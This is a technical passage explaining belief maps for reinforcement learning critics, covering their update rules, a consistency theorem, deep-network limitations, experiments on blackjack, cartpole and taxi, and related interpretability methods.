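An explainer who does not know the transitions can sometimes infer them from the values. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, considers environments where each action always leads to the same next state and where the explainer knows the rewards and the discount. Rearranging the equation for Q-values gives the value of the next state:

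V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r(s, a)) / γ

In the original chain of key, door and vault, the door has a Q-value of 9 and a reward of 0, so the next state must be worth 10. That state must be the vault, because no other state has that value. The method tolerates some error in the critic's estimates as long as the state values are far enough apart. The smallest gap in the chain is 0.9, for which Adamczyk's bound allows errors of up to about 0.21. When several states share the required value, the method can only return all of them as candidates.

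How often this happens depends on the rewards. Letcher and colleagues proved that, in an environment with finitely many states and no randomness, an explainer can identify the transitions from one set of exact Q-values for almost every reward function. If rewards were drawn at random from a continuous range, a tie would have zero probability. But people usually choose rewards by hand and set most of them to zero. In a maze with a single rewarded goal, all squares at the same distance from the goal have the same optimal value, so the Q-values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not always which square it leads to.

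Values for additional reward functions can resolve ties and also deal with randomness. Suppose one has the values of the same policy under n reward functions. Put the reward functions side by side as the columns of a matrix R, and the matching value functions as the columns of a matrix W. Then W = MR. If the reward functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, R has an inverse and

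M = WR⁻¹

Fewer reward functions may be enough when the explainer already knows part of the answer. In the example with two rooms, one additional critic would distinguish the two training sets. If it learned from the same episodes with a reward of 10 in the east room and 0 in the west room, its value for the key would be 7.29 with the first set and 0.81 with the second.

Some agents learn values for many goals, though usually with a different policy for each. Letcher and colleagues showed that n reward functions are still enough to identify the transitions in almost all cases if the explainer knows the policies. Their method, P-learning, starts from a guess at the transitions and adjusts it to fit the agent's Q-values as closely as possible. Where the Q-values don't determine the transitions, the tabular version keeps the initial guess. A post hoc method can therefore return a precise answer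 that partly reflects its initial guess.

In their experiments, the method often needed fewer goals than the theory requires. In a grid of four connected rooms, one goal was enough for almost perfect recovery when moves were deterministic. Four goals were needed when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. They also tested a simulated two-jointed arm that had learned to bring its fingertip to four positions. Its Q-values were only roughly correct, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered model of the arm's movements had an error of 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model performed almost optimally on three new goals, one of which was to reach a target joint velocity.

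*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the idea to agents whose values are unavailable. It proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, its policy determines an approximate model of the environment. The proof gives a procedure for extracting this model by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals and observing which goal in each pair it pursues.

These results weaken the case against post hoc explanation for agents with many goals, but an ordinary critic has learned from one reward function. An engineer can use the training record to find out what such a critic's values were based on. A belief map's update uses the state and action just experienced, the next state, the learning rate, and the next action used in the Q-learning update. Yau and colleagues point out that keeping the map doesn't change what the agent learns, so an engineer can also calculate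 it afterwards from a saved log.

The log must contain every update in order, including its reward and learning rate, as well as the initial values and how any ties were broken. If the agent learned from a replay buffer, the log must also include which experiences it drew and when. Replaying the updates rebuilds the Q-table step by step, which shows the next action each update used. The resulting belief map is exactly the same as one recorded during training.

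An engineer who has only the stored experiences can still count the transitions, use their frequencies as P, and calculate (I − γP)⁻¹ for the learned policy. In the two-room example, this gives the occupancies in the table for each training set. An exact belief map could differ somewhat, because a constant learning rate gives more weight to recent updates.

Theorem 1 is too strong as a claim about all post hoc methods, since replaying a log after training is also post hoc. A narrower claim still holds. If a critic was trained on one reward function, its values alone do not, in general, determine the expected outcomes behind them. Someone who knows the policy and the real transitions can recover the agent's real future, but needs the training record to recover the future that the critic's values were learned from.

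## Belief maps recorded while the critic learns

A belief map records the expected visits while the critic is learning, so nobody has to reconstruct them from a log afterwards. Yau and colleagues keep a second table, H, beside the Q-table and update it whenever they update the critic. H has one row for each state-action pair, and each row has one entry for every pair the agent may visit from there on, which makes H a successor representation over pairs. Unlike the usual kind, each update to H repeats the critic's update, including Q-learning's choice of next action, so H stays consistent with the critic even while the policy is changing.

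### The update for Q-learning

Both tables start at zero. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r(s, a) and arrives in s′. The program then does three things:

1. It finds m, the action with the highest Q-value in s′.
2. It updates the critic: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r(s, a) + γQ(s′, m) − Q(s, a) ]
3. It updates one row of the map: H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, m) − H(s, a) ]

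Here 1(s, a) is a row with a 1 for the pair (s, a) and 0 everywhere else. If the episode ends with this step, Q(s′, m) and H(s′, m) count as zero. Every step uses the tables as they stood before the update, which matters when an action leaves the agent where it was.

The agent has one action in each state of the chain of key, door and vault. The discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the reward at the vault is 10.

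| Update | Row of the map (key, door, vault) | Row × rewards | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1, key | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Episode 1, door | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Episode 1, vault | 0, 0, 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Episode 2, key | 0.75, 0.225, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Episode 2, door | 0, 0.75, 0.225 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Episode 2, vault | 0, 0, 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Episode 3, key | 0.875, 0.45, 0.101 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

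In episode 2, the critic's target for the door is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The door's new value is half of that plus half of its old value, 0, which gives 2.25. The map's target for the door is one visit to the door plus 0.9 times the vault's row, or (0, 1, 0.45). The door's new row is half of that plus half of its old row, (0, 0.5, 0), which gives (0, 0.75, 0.225).

At the key in episode 3, the target row is (1, 0.675, 0.2025). Averaging it with the old row, (0.75, 0.225, 0), gives the last line of the table. The agent is certain to be at the key when it starts there, but the key's entry for itself is only 0.875 because the initial value of zero still has a weight of one eighth. The vault's entry is 0.101, although the true occupancy is 0.81. The row is therefore a poor forecast of where the agent will go, but it explains exactly why the critic outputs 1.01.

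Suppose the agent can also idle beside the key, and does so at the start of episode 4. Idling leaves it at the key, where going to the door has a Q-value of 1.01 and idling has 0, so m is the action of going to the door. The Q-value of idling becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.01, or about 0.46. The row for idling becomes 0.5 visits to idling, 0.39 to leaving the key, 0.20 to the door and 0.046 to the vault. Multiplying these visits by the rewards again gives 0.46.

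### Monte Carlo control and double Q-learning

A Monte Carlo critic moves Q(s, a) towards the discounted return that followed, and the map moves by the same fraction towards the discounted visits:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η [ 1(s₀, a₀) + γ1(s₁, a₁) + γ²1(s₂, a₂) + … − H(s, a) ]

Here (s₀, a₀) is the pair (s, a) itself, and the rest are the pairs the agent visited afterwards. After one episode along the chain, the key's row is 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405, and its value is 4.05. The rule printed by Yau and colleagues discounts visits from the start of the episode instead of from the pair being updated. This error has no effect at a discount of 1, which they used for all their Monte Carlo agents.

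A Monte Carlo map counts what the agent did, including its random exploratory actions, whereas a Q-learning map is computed as if the agent took the highest-valued action from s′ onwards, even if it actually took a different one.

Double Q-learning keeps two Q-tables, Q_A and Q_B, to reduce a known bias. Ordinary Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the next action and to rate it, so an action with an accidentally high estimate tends to win the choice and pass on its error. In double Q-learning, an update to Q_A chooses the next action with Q_A but takes that action's value from Q_B, and an update to Q_B does the reverse. A random draw decides which table to update. Each table needs its own map, and the maps have to cross over in the same way:

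H_A(s, a) ← (1 − η) H_A(s, a) + η [ 1(s, a) + γH_B(s′, m) ], where m has the highest value in Q_A

Suppose the first episode along the chain updates table A, giving the vault a value of 5 there, and the second updates table B. The door's value in B becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The door's row in H_B takes 0.225 visits to the vault from H_A, which accounts for the 2.25. If the update had used H_B's own row for the vault, which was still all zeros, the door's row would have accounted for none of that value.

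### Theorem 2 and its proof

Let r be the list of rewards, one for each state-action pair. Yau and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that if H and Q both start at zero, then H(s, a) · r = Q(s, a) for every pair after every update.

The proof is by induction. At the start both sides are zero. Now suppose the equation holds for every pair before some update, and write H′ and Q′ for the tables after it. The update changes only the row for (s, a), so only that row needs checking:

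H′(s, a) · r = (1 − η) H(s, a) · r + η [ 1(s, a) · r + γH(s′, m) · r ]

= (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r(s, a) + γQ(s′, m) ]

= Q′(s, a)

The second line replaces each product with the Q-value it equalled before the update. The printed proof omits the factor γ here, but the omission is harmless because the factor appears in the previous line and is needed for the conclusion. For Monte Carlo control, the bracket contains the visits recorded in the episode, and their product with r is the recorded return. For double Q-learning, the same steps work if both pairs of tables are consistent beforehand.

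Yau and colleagues define H for a deterministic environment, but the proof does not require one. It also does not require the critic to be accurate or the training to have converged.

### What the proof needs

The products must match the critic's values at the start. During training, the critic and the map must use the same learning rate, the same experiences in the same order and the same next action, and each pair must have a fixed reward. The learning rate may change as long as it stays the same for both.

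Many programmers break the starting condition on purpose by setting all Q-values high so that the agent tries everything. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) showed that raising the starting values by Φ(s) leads to the same updates as leaving them alone and adding an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step. High starting values therefore act like rewards that r leaves out. If the vault's value starts at 20, one update at a learning rate of 0.5 brings it to 15, but a map that started at zero accounts for only 0.5 × 10 = 5 of that.

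*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) argues that Wiewiora's equivalence requires an identical sequence of samples, which is unrealistic for two separate agents. A critic and its belief map always meet this condition because they learn from the same stream of experience.

Every entry of the map must use the same next action, the one the critic chooses. Suppose the door has two exits, one to the vault and one to a storeroom with a reward of 8. If each entry instead assumed the exit that led to the most visits to its own room, the key's row would give both rooms 0.81. The total would be 14.58, which the agent could get only by going through both exits at once. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Russell and Zimdars, describes the same problem in agents built from several parts, each with its own reward function. The agent behaved suboptimally when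 each part ran Q-learning on its own, but learned an optimal policy when each part ran Sarsa, which bootstraps from the action the agent takes next.

Ties are an exception. If two actions share the highest Q-value, the map can follow either and remain consistent, because both rows have the same product with r. The two maps may still list different future states.

The condition on rewards fails whenever a pair gives different rewards at different times. Say the vault gives a reward of 10 on the first visit and 0 on the second. At a learning rate of 0.5, the critic's estimate goes to 5 and then to 2.5. The map now holds 0.75 visits to the vault, and multiplying that by the average reward of 5 gives 3.75. Counting the two outcomes separately gives the critic's estimate of 2.5, from 0.25 visits with a reward of 10 and 0.5 visits with a reward of 0. Yau and colleagues did this for blackjack, where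 the dealer's hand makes the reward random. They added four states for the possible endings: going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

### Starting a map in the middle of training

Two further results follow from the update rules, although Yau and colleagues do not state them. One concerns adding a belief map to a critic that has already been learning.

Number the pairs from 1 to n, so that Q and r are columns of n numbers and H is an n × n matrix. Let x be the pair being updated and y the next pair, (s′, m). Both rules then have the same form:

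Q′ = AQ + ηEr

H′ = AH + ηE

E is zero except for a 1 in row x, column x. A is the identity matrix except in row x, which has 1 − η in column x and ηγ in column y. (If x and y are the same pair, the two numbers add up. If the episode ends, only 1 − η remains.) Multiplying the second equation by r and subtracting it from the first gives

Q′ − H′r = A(Q − Hr)

Each update therefore multiplies the gap between the critic and the map's total by A. If the starting values match, the gap starts at zero and stays there, as in Theorem 2. If they don't, the new gap at x is (1 − η) times the old gap at x plus ηγ times the gap at y. The largest gap in the table can't grow, and once every pair has been updated, it is at most 1 − η(1 − γ) times its former size.

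Suppose the critic's values have converged to 8.1, 9 and 10 along the chain when the engineer starts a belief map at zero. Training continues at a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows how much of each original gap is left.

| Episodes since the map started | Vault | Door | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 39% | 68% |
| 44 | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| 81 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |

The vault ends the episode, so its gap shrinks by a tenth each time. The door inherits part of the vault's gap, and the key inherits part of the door's, so gaps take longest to close in states far from the reward. If the map started at zero, the remaining gap is exactly the part of the critic's current value that comes from the values it had before the map began. An engineer can read off this unexplained part for each pair.

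Each update also multiplies the difference between a late map and the full map, recorded from the beginning, by A. Therefore each entry of the late map, not just the total, approaches the corresponding entry of the full map.

How fast the gap closes depends on the training schedule. Suppose the learning rate for each entry is one divided by its number of updates so far. If the engineer starts the map after 1,000 updates, half of a terminal entry's gap remains after another 1,000. A state-action pair that the agent has stopped trying keeps its gap indefinitely. This is a problem when comparing the best action with an alternative, because a trained agent rarely takes the alternative. The critic must also keep learning, because the formula assumes that both tables update together at every step.

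Closing the gap makes a map consistent with the critic but doesn't ensure that its visit counts are correct, despite Yau and colleagues' claim about randomly initialised maps. If training continues on a small, unrepresentative set of stored episodes, the gap closes, but the map converges to the visit frequencies in those episodes rather than the true ones.

### The map as a sensitivity to training rewards

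The other result explains what a single entry of H means. The matrices A and E depend on which pairs the agent visited, on the next actions and on the learning rates, but they contain no rewards. For a fixed sequence of experiences and next actions, Q is therefore linear in r, with H as the matrix of coefficients. The entry of H in row (s, a) and column j is the amount by which Q(s, a) would have risen if the reward for pair j had been one unit higher throughout training.

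This holds in the chain. After the key's update in episode 3, the key's row is 0.875, 0.45 and 0.101. If the door's reward had been 2 from the beginning, the row implies that the key's value would be 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 higher, 1.91 instead of 1.01. Rerunning the updates with the new reward gives the door a value of 1 after episode 1 and 3.75 after episode 2, and gives the key 0.45 after episode 2 and 1.91 after episode 3.

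For this reading, H must start at zero, but Q can start anywhere because its starting values do not depend on the rewards. If an engineer instead fills H with invented visits to match a high starting value of Q, the map is consistent with Q from the beginning, but its entries give the wrong sensitivities until the invented visits fade.

It also shows when a belief map passes the retraining test. If an engineer removes j's reward, the map predicts that Q(s, a) will fall by that reward multiplied by the map's entry for j. The prediction is exact if every update uses the same next action as before. This is always true for Monte Carlo updates on stored episodes, which don't choose a next action, and for a critic that evaluates a fixed policy.

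In Q-learning, changing a reward can change which action is chosen. In the earlier example, the door has two exits, one to a vault with a reward of 10 and one to a storeroom with a reward of 8. After convergence, the key is worth 8.1, and its row in the map has 0.81 visits to the vault and none to the storeroom. If the engineer lowers the vault's reward to 9, the map correctly predicts 7.29 for the key. If the engineer removes the reward, the map predicts 0, but retraining will switch the choice at the door to the storeroom and give the key a value of 0.81 × 8 = 6.48.

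The retrained critic's value is never lower than the map's prediction, provided that both tables start at zero and the learning rate is at most 1. This follows by induction, because the highest value in s′ in the retrained critic is at least as large as the value of the action that was originally chosen. When the engineer removes a positive reward, the map may therefore overstate the fall in value but can't understate it. The argument does not cover double Q-learning, where the action with the highest value in one table may have a low value in the other.

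An engineer with a log can also find the update at which the prediction stops being exact. For each update, the engineer multiplies the rows for the actions available in s′ by the altered rewards. The prediction stays exact as long as the original action still has the highest product. Once another action overtakes it, a retrained critic would bootstrap from that action instead, so the prediction is no longer exact.

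Similar results exist for fully converged values in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) points out that the reward function affects an optimal Q-value both through the rewards the agent collects and through the choice of best policy. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) proves that holding the best policy fixed still gives the correct gradient of the Q-value with respect to the reward parameters, except on a set of reward functions with measure zero. With one parameter for each state-action pair's reward, that gradient is the occupancy table of the best policy.

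The exceptions arise from ties, like the one behind Theorem 1. If the vault and the storeroom both pay 10, raising the vault's reward by 1 raises the key's value by 0.81, but lowering the reward by 1 leaves the key's value unchanged. The map's entry for the vault will be 0.81, 0 or a number in between, depending on how the critic broke the tie during training.

### Linear critics with shared features

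A linear critic describes each pair by a list of features, x(s, a), and multiplies them by a list of weights, θ, to get Q(s, a) = x(s, a) · θ. It learns by changing the weights:

θ ← θ + η [ r(s, a) + γ x(s′, m) · θ − x(s, a) · θ ] x(s, a)

One update now shifts the value of every pair that shares a feature with (s, a). The map can use the same features, with a separate list of weights for each of its n entries. These lists are the columns of a matrix W. Each column follows the rule for θ, except that its reward is 1 when (s, a) is the pair it counts and 0 otherwise. Because the rule is linear, Wr, the sum of the columns weighted by the rewards of the pairs they count, also follows the rule for θ. If θ = Wr at the start, the two remain equal after every update, so H(s, a) · r = Q(s, a) for all pairs.

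*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already proved a closely related result, with tables as a special case. A single proof covers both Q-learning and the evaluation of a fixed policy. The agent in that paper predicts future features instead of visits to pairs, so the proof also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of the features. Counting visits to pairs removes that requirement. Blier and colleagues describe the equivalent for states. With fixed features, one of their updates amounts to using linear TD to learn a value function for each state, with the reward placed at that state alone.

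The gap formula also applies to linear TD learning. *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2024) writes the averaged update as the weights multiplied by a matrix that doesn't depend on the rewards, plus a term that is linear in the rewards. Each update again multiplies the gap θ − Wr by a matrix, but this matrix doesn't necessarily shrink the gap. Linear Q-learning can diverge, and a late map may then never match the critic. A map whose starting values match the critic's stays consistent with it even while both diverge.

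Shared features do change what the entries look like. Suppose a critic represents both the door and the vault with a single feature equal to 1, so they always have the same value. With a learning rate of 0.5, an update at the vault followed by one at the door brings this value to 4.75. Their shared row has 0.5 visits to the door and 0.475 to the vault. The 0.5 is wrong as a forecast for the vault, because the agent can't get from the vault to the door. It is still correct as a sensitivity, since the critic's estimate for the vault would be 0.5 higher if the door's reward had been 1.

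### Why the guarantee fails for deep networks

For a critic that is a deep network, Yau and colleagues train a second network to output the map. Its loss function is

L(θ_H) = E[ ( 1(s, a) + γH(s′, m; θ_H⁻) − H(s, a; θ_H) )² ]

The critic's network chooses m. The symbol θ_H stands for the weights of the map's network and θ_H⁻ for an older copy of them, which keeps the target steady between copies. The square applies to every entry of the row. (The printed formula has s in place of s′ in the second term.)

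They acknowledge that Theorem 2 no longer applies, which they attribute to random starting weights. The two networks begin with unrelated outputs, so the base case of the induction fails. Their training settings also break the inductive step. Otherwise, training might close the gap, as it does for a table.

The critic and the belief map use networks with separate weights and different shapes. In the taxi task, where an agent collects and delivers a passenger, the critic takes in 4 numbers, through layers of 500 and 2,000 units. The map's network takes in a list of 500 states and a list of 6 actions, through layers of 1,024, 128 and 2,048 units. An update on one experience changes both networks' outputs for other states, but by different amounts, so the two would diverge even if both initially output zero everywhere.

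Both networks learn with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so their effective step sizes differ. Adam also makes learning non-linear in the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten would make the critic's gradients about ten times larger at the start of training, but Adam's steps would hardly change. The map's total would therefore grow tenfold, but the critic's values would not.

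The Huber loss has a similar effect. It is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits how far any single error can move an estimate. For example, the critic and the map might each start with a table entry of zero for the vault, with a learning rate of 0.5 and the usual threshold of 1. The critic's error is 10 but counts as 1, so its estimate moves to 0.5 instead of 5. The map's error is only 1, so its entry moves to 0.5 as usual. Multiplied by the reward of 10, the map's entry gives a value of 5, while the critic outputs 0.5. Yau and colleagues also clip gradients to between −1 and 1, which again limits large errors in the critic more than small errors in the map.

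The induction still holds with replay buffers, batches of experiences and older copies of the weights, as long as the critic and the map draw the same batches and copy their weights at the same times. This is because the older copies were consistent too.

Yau and colleagues expect a suitably trained map network to minimise its own loss, as the critic's network does. If both losses reached zero for the same policy, the two outputs would agree. In practice, each network has some remaining error, and these errors need not match.

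The algebra for linear critics suggests a possible fix, in which the critic and the map share every layer except the last. Both last layers would start at zero and learn by plain gradient steps of equal size on a squared loss. θ = Wr would then hold however the shared layers changed during training, so the map would be consistent with the critic. But the map would no longer measure how sensitive the critic's values are to the reward, because different rewards would have led the shared layers to learn different features.

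The belief map's size is a separate obstacle. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, so the Q-table has 3,000 entries, one for each state-action pair. The full belief map has 3,000 × 3,000, or 9 million. Each update changes a row of 3,000 numbers in the belief map but only one in the Q-table. A reviewer of the paper by Yau and colleagues noted that this could substantially increase the memory and computation that Q-learning needs.

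The taxi's map network keeps its output small by producing only 500 numbers for a given state and action, one for each future state. It therefore doesn't record which action the agent is expected to take in each future state, so its entries can't be multiplied by a reward that depends on that action. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to a few concepts that people understand rather than to individual states. A chess program could then explain a move as one that will lead to a pinned knight.

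## What the belief-map experiments showed

Yau and colleagues tested belief maps on three small tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of practice environments. In blackjack, the agent sees its own cards and one of the dealer's, and decides whether to take another card. The researchers trained it for 500,000 episodes, using the four added end states that give each outcome a fixed reward. In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The positions and speeds vary continuously, so the researchers divided their ranges into 162 cells and treated each cell as a state. In taxi, the agent drives on a grid of 25 squares. The passenger can be at one of four stops or in the cab, and the destination is one of the four stops, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. For cartpole and taxi, the researchers trained deep agents as well as tabular ones.

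### Measurements and pictures

The researchers checked the tabular maps for consistency by multiplying them by the rewards to rebuild the Q-values. In cartpole, the result matched the agent's own Q-table up to rounding error. Theorem 2 already guarantees this, so the check mainly confirms that the program follows the update rule. Cartpole is also a weak test because every step in the standard version gives a reward of 1. Multiplying a row by the rewards therefore only adds up its entries, so a map with the right number of visits in entirely the wrong cells would also have passed.

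The evidence for the deep agents' maps consists of pictures. In cartpole these maps are fuzzier than the tabular ones, and a reviewer asked how to interpret this. The researchers suspected either a low learning rate, made worse by updates in which nearly every entry is zero, or a replay buffer full of poor experiences. They considered the second possibility an insight provided by the method. The blur would be informative about the critic if the poor experiences had distorted the critic in the same way, but not if the map's network had simply learned too slowly. Readers can't tell from the pictures which of these happened.

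The submitted draft described a bias in the deep agent that the same reviewer could not find in the taxi figure. The researchers replied that the sentence was left over from an earlier draft with different results.

The paper also gives two discounts for the tabular taxi agent, 1 in the main text and 0.9 in the supplement. Readers need to know which is right because the discount changes the map's entries. A square that the taxi is certain to cross once has an entry of 1 with a discount of 1, however far away it is, but an entry of 0.35 with a discount of 0.9 if it is ten steps away.

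### The blackjack agent with a biased buffer

The most informative case began when a peer reviewer of the paper by Yau and colleagues asked what a belief map offers beyond running the trained policy and recording the states it visits. In response, the researchers trained a blackjack agent on a small, biased replay buffer and compared its belief map with a forward simulation. The published figure starts from a hand worth 7 with the dealer showing a 5. The researchers told the reviewers that the buffer had led the agent to believe that taking a card on 15 always leads to 20.

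The standard version of the game draws each card as if from a full deck. A hand of 15 with no ace counting as 11 becomes 20 only if the next card is a 5, which has a 1 in 13 chance. Seven of the thirteen ranks, from 7 up to the king, take the hand over 21. A win pays 1 and a loss −1, so even an agent that won every surviving hand would average only 6/13 − 7/13, or about −0.08, by taking a card. But a critic trained only on examples where 15 became 20 will give taking a card the value of holding 20, which usually wins.

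A forward simulation shows many of these hands going bust, so the engineer can see that the critic's value is too high, but not why. The belief map shows visits to 20 where the simulation shows a spread of totals and many busts. By comparing the two, the engineer knows to look in the buffer for hands of 15. Someone who didn't know the odds could not find the fault from the map alone, since nothing in it marks the visits to 20 as unrealistic.

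The reviewer also asked about simulating the policy in a model fitted to the stored data. Such a model would send every 15 to 20, as the map does. The map is most useful when the agent has discarded its early experiences, as agents with limited buffers do, because the map still reflects how those experiences influenced the critic, while a model fitted to the remaining data may not.

One reviewer raised the paper's score because of the new figure. The reviewer who had asked about simulation still objected that the example proved only that someone can engineer a mismatch between the agent's expectations and the environment, not that mismatches cause trouble in realistic training. The reviewer thought they probably do. The meta-review of the paper by Yau and colleagues also called the mismatch a major assumption and asked for experiments to show that it holds in the real world. Some mismatch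 is almost inevitable while a critic is still learning, as the key's early entry of 0.101 for the vault showed. It is unknown how often a large mismatch remains at the end of ordinary training.

### Testing whether a map shows intent

Another reviewer asked how anyone could confirm or refute what the maps appear to show, and suggested building an agent whose intent is known in advance or using a map to change an agent's behaviour. The researchers cited the mistrained blackjack agent and Theorem 2. The theorem establishes only consistency, so it doesn't answer the question. The blackjack agent is better evidence because the researchers had chosen its buffer, so they knew which transitions its values depended on, and the map displayed them. A stronger test would be to correct the buffer, retrain the agent and see whether it stops taking cards on 15.

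In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested falsifiable claims about a much larger critic. They trained a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and took its critic after 10 billion steps. They then edited one or two details of a state and recorded how the critic's value changed. For each rule of the game, they specified how the values should rank if the critic had learned it. For example, an agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. In 95.61% of cases, the critic gave a state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe a higher value than versions lacking either or both. The equivalent ranking for iron and a stone pickaxe held in 87.67% of cases.

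These tests show that the critic responds to the right combinations of objects. A critic could pass them by assigning a high value to each combination, without representing the events that follow, so the tests don't show that it has the "world model" the paper describes.

The same agent ended 69% of its evaluation episodes by walking into lava, which stops the episode without a negative reward. In about 72% of these cases, the critic's value was negative just beforehand, and Naderi and colleagues suggest that the agent had recognised its health was about to decline. When they added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and improved at its two hardest tasks. The reviewer had asked for this kind of intervention, but the penalty would deter the agent whatever the critic had expected. A belief map could test the explanation more directly by showing whether the negative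 values came from expected losses of health.

### Contrastive maps

To explain why an agent prefers action a to action b, Yau and colleagues subtract one row of the map from the other:

H(s, a) − H(s, b)

Subtracting the row for action b from the row for action a gives positive entries for outcomes the agent expects more often after a, and negative entries for those it expects more often after b. Multiplying each row's entries by their rewards and summing gives that action's Q-value, so doing the same with the difference gives Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

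One of the taxi examples has two equally good routes. Their Q-values are equal, so they don't show that the routes differ. Suppose each route crosses three squares that the other doesn't before they meet, each step has a reward of −1, and the discount is 0.9. The contrastive map then has entries of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 along the first route and −0.9, −0.81 and −0.729 along the second. These entries cancel when multiplied by the reward and summed, which is why the Q-values are equal, but the map still shows both routes.

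A contrastive map can have a non-zero entry for a square that the taxi visits after both actions. A reviewer was puzzled by such squares in one picture, and the researchers explained that the discount gave the visits different strengths. With a discount of 0.9, if the taxi reaches a square after three steps in one case and five in the other, the entries are 0.729 and 0.590, and the contrastive map shows a difference of 0.139.

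Another reviewer asked why the map should count future states rather than future actions. The researchers replied that their method could easily count actions, but the result would be less informative. For the taxi, a map of actions would show how often the agent drives in each direction over an episode, whereas a map of states shows the route.

### Simulating the consequences instead

The forward simulations of van der Waa and colleagues can answer questions about a whole alternative plan, such as going right until the agent hits a wall and then going up. Their method trains a second set of values, Q_I, that favours the actions in the question, and adds it to the agent's learned values, Q_t:

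Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The influence of Q_I fades with distance from the current state, so the alternative policy gradually returns to the agent's own. A belief map can't show the effects of such a policy, because each of its rows covers only a single action followed by the critic's preferred continuation.

The simulation has its own limitations. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, notes that the method must train a new policy for each explanation and that its demonstration covered only a grid world. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* adds that the method follows only the most likely path. In blackjack, that path can be misleading. An agent that takes a card on 12, with no ace counting as 11, goes bust with probability 4/13 and reaches each total from 13 to 21 with probability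 1/13. The most likely path therefore ends in a bust, although the hand survives with probability 9/13. A belief map would include all ten outcomes. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could build a full chain of possible states instead.

The intended audiences also differ. Van der Waa and colleagues designed their explanations for non-experts in reinforcement learning, and asked 82 participants to choose between pairs of examples. The participants preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The belief-map researchers told a reviewer that their method was for reinforcement learning practitioners trying to understand their agents. They saw little point in a user study comparing it with an earlier method, because they thought the study would only show which kind of information suited the chosen task.

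That reply leaves open whether practitioners find faults faster with a map than without one. A study can measure this sort of benefit. Towers asked 100 people to identify the goal of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man from explanations of its decisions, and found that explanations of the agent's future worked significantly better than two baselines. The study did not test belief maps.

### What an expected count leaves out

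Suppose a map has an entry of 0.5 for each of two rooms, both rooms give a reward of 10, and the discount is 1. The agent may visit exactly one of the rooms, with equal probability for each, or it may visit both rooms half the time and neither otherwise. The map and the value of 10 are the same in both cases, but the agent always receives 10 in the first case and receives either 20 or nothing in the second. An agent that always visits both rooms could also have these entries if its map has had only one Monte Carlo update at a learning rate of 0.5.

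The missing information doesn't make the map a worse explanation of the critic's value, because that value is also an expected total. It does matter to someone who wants to know what the agent will do or how much its results will vary.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* splits the counts by time, which recovers some of the lost information. Such a split would still give each room a probability of one half, and it wouldn't show whether visiting one room rules out visiting the other.

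The distributional successor measure of Wiltzer and colleagues does show this, because it assigns probabilities to whole patterns of future visits. For the first agent, it would give a probability of one half to "east room only" and one half to "west room only". For the second, it would divide the probability between "both" and "neither". Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the measure with a fixed number of generative models, each of which samples states from one possible future. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent towards the corner of whichever quarter it is in. Their models learned distinct futures, whereas models trained independently all learned roughly the same average.

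The extra information can change which policy looks better. For one reward function, the method correctly found that one policy had the higher average return, while another had the higher average over its worst 40% of outcomes. Expected counts could have shown only the difference in average return. But Wiltzer and colleagues learn the measure for a fixed policy and don't update it alongside a critic, so it describes the policy's possible futures rather than the history of a critic's values.

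### Later work on belief maps

As of December 2026, no one has published a test of belief maps on a large deep agent, and the only independent replication is a student project. Lambertini and Landini reimplemented the method for a university course in 2020/21 (*RL FinalProject*) and produced belief maps for cartpole and taxi, but their project page gives no numbers. A study of a taxi with limited fuel decomposed its agents only after training.

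Towers says the original experiments showed that the maps can accurately predict which states an agent will visit. That claim goes beyond what the numerical check tested, since the check compared Q-values rather than visits, and the biased blackjack map was informative because its prediction was wrong. Towers also argues that the method inherently scales poorly, because it requires a list of every possible state and continuous states have to be divided into cells.

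Splitting a value by time avoids this difficulty, because the size of the output depends on the number of time steps rather than the number of states. Towers and colleagues used such a split with agents that play Atari games from screen images, and observed that nobody had shown either of the existing splits by state to work in complex environments. The other split by state, which Tsuchiya and colleagues proposed in 2023 and applied to allocating resources in a power system, reports the expected reward from a few types of state. It needs far fewer outputs than a belief map, but a person has to define the types beforehand, and so decide which differences between states matter.

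## Successor features and critics built from predictions

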